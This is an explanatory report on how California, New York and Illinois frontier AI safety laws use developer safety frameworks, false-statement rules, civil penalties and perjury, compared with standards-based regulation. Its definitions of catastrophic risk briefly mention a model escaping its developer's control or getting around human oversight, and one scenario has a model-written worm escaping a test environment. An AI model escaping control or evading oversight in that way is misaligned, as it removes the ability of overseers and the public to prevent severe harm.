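# AI safety laws that rely on developer attestations and lawsuits, compared with standards-based regulation

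## Two ways to make AI developers answerable for safety

Frontier AI safety laws put duties on the companies building the largest and most capable AI models. They aim to prevent severe harms, such as mass-casualty weapons made with a model's help, large cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act partly overlaps with these laws. Legislators have two main methods. The first is to let the developer write its own safety plan, require it to be truthful about whether it followed the plan, and leave the courts to deal with false statements and resulting harm. The second is to measure the developer against technical requirements that somebody else wrote or recognised.

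Suppose a company is a week away from releasing a very large model. Its engineers have tested whether the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, found that it helps a little, and added filters. A government could require an attestation, a formal statement, often signed by a named officer, that the company followed its own plan for the tests and filters. Or it could require proof that they met a standard set by outsiders. Each requirement has an obvious weakness. An officer can honestly attest that the engineers tested for the two days the plan promised, even if two days was nowhere near enough. And a company can meet every item in a standard but still release something hazardous, if the standard was written before anyone had thought of the dangerous capability.

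### Three separate choices

The contrast between the two methods combines three design choices: who writes the content of the duty, when the law acts, and who enforces it. Each choice can be made separately, so a law built on attestations can act before harm occurs and rely on a regulator, while a law built on standards can wait for harm and rely on courts.

The first point of comparison is who writes the safety rules. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, meaning its own plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. The law lists ten topics the plan has to cover, but the developer decides what to say about them, including the thresholds at which it would count a model as dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains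 that the state trusts companies to design the safeguards because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends the same choice on the grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

The case for having outsiders write safety standards predates the American statutes. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) thought self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. They wanted companies, governments and others to develop safety standards together, and considered a supervisory authority or a licensing system to enforce them. They also wanted a process for revising the standards quickly, so they accepted much of the objection about speed but did not think it ruled out standards.

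*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three levers: safety practices that regulators mandate in advance, sanctions for companies that fail to comply, and damages once somebody has suffered harm. The usual division into "before harm" and "after harm" tends to obscure the second. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that broke its own framework even if nobody was hurt, so the state can act after the breach and possibly before any harm. The developer must publish a report on a new model before or at the moment of release, but it does not need anyone's permission to release the model. A licensing system would intervene earlier, because the company would have to wait for an official to approve deployment, or even training.

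Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to choose one, but they see reasons to keep both. A regulator can require precautions against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns, where the threat of damages is a weak deterrent. A court, which judges one case after the event, can also find a company careless for skipping a precaution that no regulator had thought to require.

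An AI safety law may let a prosecutor bring criminal charges, an attorney general (a state's chief legal officer) sue on the state's behalf, a regulator make rules and impose sanctions, or an injured person sue for compensation. A single law may combine several of these. In New York, the Attorney General sues for penalties, while a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad.

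The three choices are independent, and courts already combine them in an unusual way. They generally treat a company's failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, so a standards body's document can decide a private lawsuit after harm has occurred, without any regulator being involved.

### The laws so far

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). CIO Dive reported that the bill would have required developers, among other things, to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month after it passed and convened a working group of experts. SB 53 grew out of that group's report. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than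 its predecessor".

New York took a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after pressure from the technology industry, and the final requirements for developers were weaker than those in the legislature's version, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Amendments in March 2026 aligned the act with California's. Illinois adopted most of the same provisions that summer and added a yearly audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not require.

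The table places these laws on the three axes, along with ordinary negligence law, which predates them all. "Before harm" means the state can enforce the duty without waiting for an injury.

| Law | Who writes the content | When it acts | Who enforces | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developer, within duties from the legislature | Before and after harm | Attorney General | Veto on 29 September 2024 |
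| California SB 53 | Developer, on topics from the legislature | Before harm | Attorney General | Signature on 29 September 2025; in effect from 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer, on topics from the legislature | Before harm | Attorney General; financial regulator | Signature on 19 December 2025; amendments on 27 March 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, on topics from the legislature | Before harm | Attorney General; emergency management agency | Signature on 6 July 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
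| EU AI Act | Legislature, with technical detail from standards bodies | Before harm | Regulators | In force from 1 August 2024; duties start in stages |
| Negligence law in US states | Courts, case by case | After harm | Injured person | Long-standing |

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* gives the veto date, a legal briefing on Mondaq reports the signing of the Illinois law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes that law's staggered start.

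No federal statute overrides the state laws yet, though one could. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). At the start of December she was still reworking the bill, and her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

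### The legal terms

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a scenario that helps explain the vocabulary. Researchers at a company prompt a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm to find out whether it can. The worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and does a great deal of damage.

Under civil liability, the owner of a ruined machine can sue the company, which pays her if she wins. She usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care (the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances) and that this failure caused her loss. Everyone owes this duty of care to the people they foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. In California, this duty is based on section 1714 of the Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cites as existing law.

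Under strict liability, she would not have to prove that the company was careless, because it would owe her compensation even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably be added to the list, but they note that judges are reluctant to expand it.

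A company pays a civil penalty to the state for breaking a statute, and the state can collect it without a victim or a criminal conviction. Criminal liability requires a prosecutor and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it can lead to prison for an individual. It matters in this field mostly because a law can require an officer to certify a fact under penalty of perjury, and an officer who knew the statement was false can be prosecuted.

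A private right of action is the right of individuals to sue under a particular statute. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, creates no such right, and neither does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California's law lets only the Attorney General sue for penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. The worm's victims can still sue for negligence without a private right of action, because all three statutes preserve rights and remedies under existing law. They may also be able to use the company's breach of the statute as evidence, because courts often give weight to the violation of a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

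A safe harbour protects those who meet stated conditions from some or all liability. California has a very narrow one for incident reporting. The state may designate federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that declares it will follow those rules, and does, meets the state's reporting duty. Two bills, Illinois SB 3444 and California SB 813, would create broader safe harbours that shield developers from lawsuits in exchange for published plans or certification.

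The three state laws apply only to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Later training on top of an existing model counts towards this compute threshold. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for its stricter tier of general-purpose models.

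Legislators use computing power as a stand-in for dangerous capability, which is their actual concern. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it in 2023 as an initial way to pick out the models to watch, but warned that better data or algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. Its advantage is that a company can estimate it before training starts. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can know before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The number of covered models will probably grow fast in any case. The Mondaq briefing put it at a handful in mid-2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

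### Two meanings of "standard"

Legal theorists have long contrasted rules with standards, and they use "standard" in nearly the opposite sense from engineers. To them, a rule is precise, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a standard is open-ended, such as a requirement to drive with reasonable care. Applying a standard therefore takes judgement, usually after the fact, rather than just checking a number.

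In "standards-based regulation", "standard" means what it does to engineers, a written technical document with requirements that an examiner can check. Legal theorists would call many of those requirements rules. Their favourite example of a standard is reasonable care, which belongs to the lawsuit side of this comparison. Van der Merwe and colleagues correctly use both senses in one paragraph, writing of the negligence standard and of industry standards. Davis Wright Tremaine, in its commentary on Illinois, calls the three state laws a "de facto national compliance standard", which means only that developers operating nationwide will have to follow them. From here on, "standard" without further explanation means the written technical kind.

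### Mixed laws

Real laws mix the two methods, so the comparison has to be between individual mechanisms (a signed statement, an outside audit, a recognised standard, a damages suit) rather than pure types of law. Illinois is the clearest example, because the developer writes the plan but an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer has met its statutory duties, including the duty to comply with that plan. A developer can also satisfy the Illinois act by meeting designated federal requirements, if those include comparable audits. The EU AI Act relies more on standards but also uses attestation, since the provider of a high-risk system must sign a declaration that the system conforms.

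Although SB 53 leaves much to the developer, it can make outside standards enforceable. The developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards, but the law doesn't require it to adopt any particular one. The developer must comply with its own framework, however, so if it commits there to following a technical standard and then departs from it, the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

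## What developers must state and what makes a statement false

To punish a developer for a false statement, a state has to show that the statement was false, and how hard that is depends mostly on what the developer was required to state. That requirement changed several times in SB 1047 between April and August 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted a different one.

### Four kinds of statement

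The company in the earlier example is a week from releasing a model and has found that the model helps a novice a little with a dangerous pathogen. One of its officers could sign any of four different statements.

The simplest kind of statement is about a past fact, such as "Six biologists tested the model for pathogen assistance on 3 and 4 March." Test logs, payroll records or testimony from one of the biologists could show this to be false without anyone in the courtroom needing to know much about AI.

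A company that states "We followed our safety framework when we tested this model" is claiming that it complied with its own plan. To disprove the statement, the state needs to know what the plan required as well as what the company did. Logs showing two days of testing would make the statement false if the plan required ten days, but they would prove very little if the plan required only "appropriate" testing.

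The officer might instead give a judgement about present risk: "The model does not pose an unreasonable risk of helping anyone make a biological weapon." Two competent teams could read the same test results and disagree. The state would have to challenge the basis of the judgement by showing that the officer did not believe it, that the company was withholding results that pointed the other way, or that no competent person would have reached it after two days of tests. An attack carried out with the model's help a month later would look very bad, but it would not prove the statement false, because even a small risk sometimes leads to harm.

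Before the model existed, the officer could also have predicted that it would not come close to having a dangerous capability. Tests of the trained model may prove that prediction wrong, but to call it a false statement, the state again needs evidence of what the officer knew, or ought to have known, on the day of signing.

The statements that are easiest to disprove are also the least informative to the public. Knowing that six biologists tested a model for two days is useful, but it does not establish whether the model is safe to release. Lawmakers who want developers to answer that question have to ask for a judgement, which is harder to prove false. In practice, most attestations combine facts and judgements, and a prosecutor who doubts a judgement will probably look for a false factual claim behind it.

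### How SB 1047 moved away from prediction

The early drafts of SB 1047 relied on developers to predict whether their models would be dangerous. Under the 8 April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide, before it started training a model large enough for the bill to cover, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications to the model. A hazardous capability was one that made certain harms significantly easier to cause, such as a mass-casualty weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage.

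A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. A developer that made the determination was exempt from these duties, but it had to send a certification under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its conclusion, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

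The bill let developers certify a planned model's abilities by comparing it with an existing model. The planned model had to be on course to score lower on every relevant benchmark (a standard test of performance) and to have no greater general capability. The existing model had to either fall outside the bill's scope and manifestly lack hazardous capabilities, or already have a positive determination. This replaced a question about danger with one about test scores, which is easier to check. It also let one certification rest on another, so an early mistake could have carried over to later models.

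Under the draft, a developer that made a good-faith error still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary duties. This protection did not apply if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model or a recognised testing body had identified it by the time of release. The state could therefore judge a developer's prediction against what others in the field had already found, as well as by the developer's state of mind.

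The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) called the determination a "limited duty exemption" and let developers choose whether to consider it. The test was also slightly easier to meet. A developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability, rather than reasonably exclude the possibility of one. The bill defined this assurance as less than full or practical certainty. The certification before training was still made under penalty of perjury.

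The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, objected that nobody could honestly give this assurance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, quotes the argument. A developer has to train a model before it can test what the model can do, but the bill required the certification before training. The Chamber called this "a perpetual catch-22" and concluded that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models altogether.

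The Chamber was right about the order of events, but its conclusion was too strong. A developer that could not certify before training could still train the model if it took on the ordinary duties. It then had to test the trained model and could claim the exemption based on the results. Some developers could also certify in advance by comparing the planned model with an older one. But that comparison also required a forecast, because an untrained model has no benchmark scores, and the person who made the forecast risked a criminal charge.

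The committee accepted the Chamber's objection that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model before it existed. It also argued that, because the bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. Its amendments abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the risks, which left the Chamber's members with more duties than before.

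The same amendments moved the decisive judgement about risk from before training to after it. The June draft would have barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. The committee replaced this with a ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a risk that developers could assess by testing the trained model.

Once the exemption was gone, the main remaining attestation was the annual certification, which the bill had required since at least April for models that did not qualify for the exemption. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The officer had to describe the dangerous capabilities the model had or might have, report the test results, and assess the risk that the company's protocol would not prevent harm even if everyone followed it. These are mostly judgements, but the committee also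 required facts about how the officer had checked the company's compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests done to support the certification, and contact details for any outsiders the officer had relied on. An officer who had signed without reading anything would therefore have had to admit it or make a false statement about past events that an investigator could easily disprove. The California Legislature's version of 3 July kept the officer's signature and the penalty of perjury.

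The final text replaced the certification with a statement of compliance to the Attorney General, no longer made under penalty of perjury. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy under the title *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The first statement was due within 30 days of a model's release or its first use outside testing, and another was due every year while the model stayed in use. The contents had hardly changed since June. The officer still had to assess the harms the model could cause and the risk that the protocol was inadequate, and describe the steps taken to verify compliance before signing.

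Even this statement was partly a judgement. The officer had to state that the company had met a section's requirements, which included taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Whether a company had taken reasonable care is the sort of question juries decide after hearing experts on both sides. The bill also reserved its large civil penalties for violations that caused harm or imminently threatened it, so a false statement that did neither would have led mainly to court orders.

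### California's SB 53

SB 53 dropped the requirement for an officer's signature. The full statute, given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require any named person to vouch for the company's compliance. It instead requires the company to publish certain documents and forbids it to mislead people about risk.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the 10^26 threshold, so the law can apply before a model is finished. A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally, such as the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

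Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to fulfil the framework for that model. The last item is the closest thing in SB 53 to a statement of compliance. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

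Under the false-statement rule, no frontier developer, whatever its size, may make a "materially false or misleading" statement about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. It also bars a large developer from making such a statement about its "implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". The statute does not define "materially", but lawyers generally use the word for something important enough to affect a reader's decision.

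The rule also covers misleading statements, so a literally true statement can violate it. For example, a company might announce that its biological tests gave no cause for concern without disclosing that it ran them on an earlier, weaker version of the model. Even if every word were true, readers would believe something false. The rule has no clause limiting it to the documents the law requires, so a blog post or an interview could presumably violate it too.

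The statute's narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits the rule. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A company that lied about how often its chatbot encourages self-harm could be liable only under some other law.

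SB 53 also exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely believes something absurd gets no protection. The rule therefore covers more than perjury does, because the Attorney General can win a case against a company that was only careless.

The exception protects mistaken judgments much more than false claims of fact. A company that claims to have run a test it never ran will struggle to show that the claim was reasonable, though it might manage if a contractor had lied to it. A company that wrongly judged a model safe after careful testing has a good defense. In effect, the Attorney General can punish false statements of fact and poorly founded opinions, but not a well-founded opinion, even if it later proves disastrous. That seems right for a rule about honesty, but it means that the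 false-statement rule cannot replace a safety requirement.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document in proper form, breaks the false-statement rule, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

SB 53's civil penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million has a legal duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no civil penalty for breaching that duty.

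The good-faith exception covers only statements. A company that accidentally breaks its framework and then sincerely reports having followed it may well be excused under the false-statement rule, but it has still failed to comply with the framework. An honest mistake would presumably help reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on severity.

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended law copies most of this, including the wording of the false-statement rule and the good-faith exception. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It exempts research at accredited colleges and universities there. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely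 with California*, a law firm's summary, gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, but the text of the amending bill has the higher figure for repeat violations. As in California, the penalty clause covers only large developers.

According to the National Law Review, the act before its amendment barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act. The amended act drops the knowledge requirement, so the state no longer has to prove the company's state of mind, although the company can argue in its defense that it acted honestly and reasonably. The amended act also covers statements outside the official documents. It no longer mentions omissions, but a company that leaves out something important may still have made a misleading statement.

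Unlike California, New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file at the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if its contents change materially. An official can easily check these facts, but they identify the company and don't cover the safety of its models. The office can take separate action against a company that files false information, after notice and a hearing. Developers also need the office's agreement to change the three-monthly schedule for summaries of internal-use risk, whereas in California they can set the schedule themselves. The New York State Senate's online copy of the statute marks the whole article as effective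 from 1 January 2027.

The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, which preceded the final version, uses the same ten topics, the same two-part rule against false statements and the same exception. It requires large developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so that their claims are easier to verify. The bill also brings back a required signature, this time from the outside lead auditor, who must sign the yearly audit report. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to public bodies, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can enforce the bill.

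The Illinois act requires large developers to have a disclosure statement from the day it takes effect, a year before they must have a safety framework. The engrossed text gives no separate start date for transparency reports, which must summarise assessments made under the framework. For that first year, the law therefore seems to require developers to summarise assessments made under a framework they do not yet have to have. This will probably cause little trouble, because any company large enough to be covered is likely to have written a framework for California already.

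The table gives the main differences for large developers. All three laws use the same false-statement rule and the same good-faith exception.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes the company's approach to ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the company handles the same topics | Describes the company's approach to the same topics |
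| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Disclosure statement | None | Yes, with renewal every two years or after a material change | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
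| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### How a voluntary plan becomes binding

The California Legislature noted in its findings for SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. A company can drop a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 makes the framework binding by requiring the company to comply with it, so the company writes the technical requirements and the state enforces them.

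Suppose a framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for biological risks before release, and the company releases one without the test. The Attorney General would need the version of the framework in force that day and evidence that the laboratory never tested the model, but would not need to show that the model was dangerous. If the company had also announced that it had followed its framework, the Attorney General could seek a second penalty for the false statement. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a company that skipped the test for three models might face penalties for one violation or three.

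SB 53 also lets a large developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification for any material change within 30 days. The statute doesn't require publication before the change takes effect, so a company could apparently remove the outside test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the public the following month. In the meantime, it would have to be careful about what it said, since claiming to follow its framework would mislead anyone who had seen only the old version. It would also eventually have to explain publicly why it had dropped a safety test the day before a release, which most companies would rather avoid.

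### The objection that the law rewards vague plans

A company that can be penalized for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer writes that it will run four named tests over at least ten days and will not release a model that raises a novice's success rate by more than a set amount. Another writes that it will carry out appropriate evaluations and apply proportionate safeguards. Both then release a model after two days of testing. Anyone with the logs can prove that the first developer broke its framework, while the second can plausibly argue that two days was appropriate. The developer that wrote the better plan is therefore more exposed to a penalty.

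A company is still tempted to loosen its commitments after publication, because it can lawfully replace any precise commitment that causes trouble with a vaguer one at the next revision.

SB 1047 would have required each protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed them. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The quality of the protocol, including how it compared with those of similar developers, would have been relevant to whether a company had taken reasonable care, so a vague protocol would have counted against the company in court. SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care and no equivalent of the clause on how detailed a protocol must be.

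Some other parts of SB 53 discourage vagueness. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a document that does not comply with the law, so a framework that skipped one of the ten required topics would be open to challenge. One of those topics is how the company defines and assesses its danger thresholds, which is hard to describe if it has none. The statute also defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which a general statement of intentions may not satisfy. Even a company with a vague framework must summarise its actual assessments and results for each model in its transparency reports, so readers would at least learn, for example, that "appropriate" meant two days.

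An Attorney General who wanted more detail could cite the Legislature's finding that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and a clause requiring courts to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes. The company's lawyers would reply that the act requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, and could add that legislators left out a stronger clause that was available from SB 1047. It is hard to say which side a court would favour, but a framework that covered every topic in general terms would have a decent chance of surviving a challenge.

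New York's version is harder to evade because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic. This gives the Attorney General a direct argument against a plan that only promises appropriate testing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the act lets the new office make rules, and the office might use them to specify how much detail is enough. Most large developers will presumably want one framework for the whole country, so from January 2027 New York's requirement could also make the frameworks they use in California and Illinois more detailed.

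Illinois relies more on its auditors, who must report whether a company has substantially complied with the law and describe any material deviations. An auditor who can read unredacted documents will spot a broken promise much more easily than the public could. But if the company promised only to test "appropriately", the auditor has little more to judge its testing against than a court would.

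## What a penalty of perjury adds

The civil penalties in California's SB 53 fall on the company. Until August 2024, SB 1047 would also have allowed prison for an officer who knowingly certified something false to the state. Investors and trade groups said this would jail developers for failing to foresee how criminals might use a model, while the bill's author said it would jail only people who lied. Who was closer to the truth depends on how California defines perjury.

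### The elements of the crime

Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true "any material matter which he or she knows to be false", either on oath or in a document that state law allows people to certify under penalty of perjury. Such a document can be ordinary paperwork. In *People v. Flores* (1995), the California Court of Appeal heard the appeal of a man whom a jury had convicted of perjury over an application for a duplicate driver's license. The section also covers documents signed outside the state, so it would apply to a company officer in Seattle as well as one in San Francisco.

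The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025) is the standard instruction that judges read to juries. For a certificate like the one in SB 1047, the prosecution would have to prove six things:

1. The officer certified something under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law permits such a certificate.
2. She willfully stated that the information was true even though she knew it was false.
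3. The information was material.
4. She knew she was making the statement under penalty of perjury.
5. She intended to certify falsely.
6. She signed the certificate and delivered it to someone, intending it to circulate as true.

A judge would have had to define "material" for an AI safety certificate. In court proceedings, information is material if it would probably influence the outcome. According to the notes to the instruction, a court has rejected this definition for required disclosure forms, so the judge has to supply one that suits the document. No judge ever had occasion to do that for an AI safety certificate, though a claim that the company had run its tests would surely be material under any sensible definition. The prosecution would not have to show that the officer knew the information was material.

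Jurors cannot find that a statement was false on one witness's word without other evidence, unless the defendant's own testimony shows that it was false. If the prosecution alleges several false statements under one charge, the jurors must all agree on at least one of them. As with any crime, the state must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *24.14 Perjury—Testimony (18 U.S.C. § 1621)*, a jury instruction for the equivalent federal offense, states the same requirement.

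According to David P. Shapiro Law, a criminal defense firm, perjury is punishable by two, three or four years in state prison and a fine of up to $10,000, though the court may grant probation. In *P. v. Rubio*, a California Court of Appeal case, the trial judge had refused probation and imposed the middle term of three years.

### Three certificates

The July 2024 version of SB 1047 still required the annual certificate to be made under penalty of perjury. If that version had become law, the requirement would have applied to the company in the earlier example.

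If a chief technology officer certifies that six biologists tested the model in March when nobody tested it, prosecutors could easily prove the statement false, but they would also have to prove that she knew it was false. A message from the head of testing telling her that the team had skipped the tests would probably be enough for a jury to convict. But if he had assured her that the tests took place and she believed him, she would not be guilty of perjury. He probably wouldn't be either, since he certified nothing.

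Now suppose the tests did take place and convinced her that the model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, and she certifies this. If somebody uses the model to make one four months later, she is still not guilty of perjury, because under the standard instruction, jurors must acquit a defendant who "actually believed that the statement was true". The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, although jurors are less likely to accept that she held an absurd one. That makes perjury narrower than SB 53's false-statement rule, which excuses a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable.

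A jury could convict the signer over her risk judgement only if she had certified an opinion she did not hold. A memo in which she warned the board that the filters would fail might prove that. A colleague's memory of her voicing doubts over lunch would not be enough on its own, because perjury cannot be proved by the uncorroborated testimony of a single witness.

It is harder to say whether an officer commits perjury if she signs without asking anyone whether the tests were done. If they never happened and she didn't know, she did not lie in the everyday sense. But section 125 of the California Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. This stops people from escaping the law by deliberately not finding out. The rule fits awkwardly with the protection for honest belief, though, because an officer who assumes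 that her staff did their jobs believes it without knowing it.

In *People v. Bass* (1959), a California Court of Appeal case, Bass had testified at his trial for possessing narcotics that a doctor gave him a prescription. The doctor said he had never seen Bass before the preliminary hearing. Bass was convicted of perjury and argued on appeal that he had been drunk at the time and had relied on what the prescription form said. The court upheld the conviction and remarked that he had at the very least spoken recklessly about something he did not know to be true, which "might well constitute perjury". But it also held that section 125 must be read together with section 118, and it distinguished Bass from someone who makes an honest mistake or has good reason to believe what he says. The court did not need the remark about recklessness to decide the case, because it was satisfied that Bass had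 set out to deceive.

On that authority, prosecutors could charge the officer who asked nothing. They would have a much better chance of convicting her if she signed despite some reason for doubt, such as a testing schedule that had plainly slipped. If she merely trusted a competent team, an acquittal looks more likely. The wording of the certificate would matter too. "The tests took place" is an unqualified statement, but "The evaluation team reports that the tests took place" is true if the team reported it, whether or not the tests happened.

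The California Legislature's draft of 3 July would have put her at greater legal risk, because it also required her to describe how she had verified compliance. She could hardly claim that describing a review she had invented was an honest mistake.

### What it adds to a civil penalty

The July draft also had a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. A large developer can treat such sums as a cost of doing business. SB 53's penalty is even easier to absorb. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million during the bill's passage, and $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any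 developer large enough to face the penalty.

The $10,000 fine for perjury is trivial by comparison, but prison is not. A company can pay its own penalty, hire the officer's lawyers and perhaps refund her fine. It cannot serve her sentence or remove the felony from her record. The threat therefore changes the decision most when the company would gain from a false certificate. If delaying a release would cost the company $50 million and the likely penalty is $10 million, the company comes out ahead by lying, while the officer who has to sign could lose several years of her life. (Officers often own a good deal of stock, so their interests are usually closer to the company's than this suggests.)

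An officer in that position has a reason to demand evidence before she signs. She might ask to see the test logs, or have the head of testing confirm in writing what his team did. The penalty could therefore improve a company's internal checks even if no prosecutor gets involved. Investigators could also consult the written confirmations later.

The penalty can also discourage an officer from asking questions, because she may learn something that makes the certificate false. If she never asks, she can still say that she believed it. Section 125 and the duty to describe the review both work against deliberate ignorance, which perjury law would otherwise reward to some extent.

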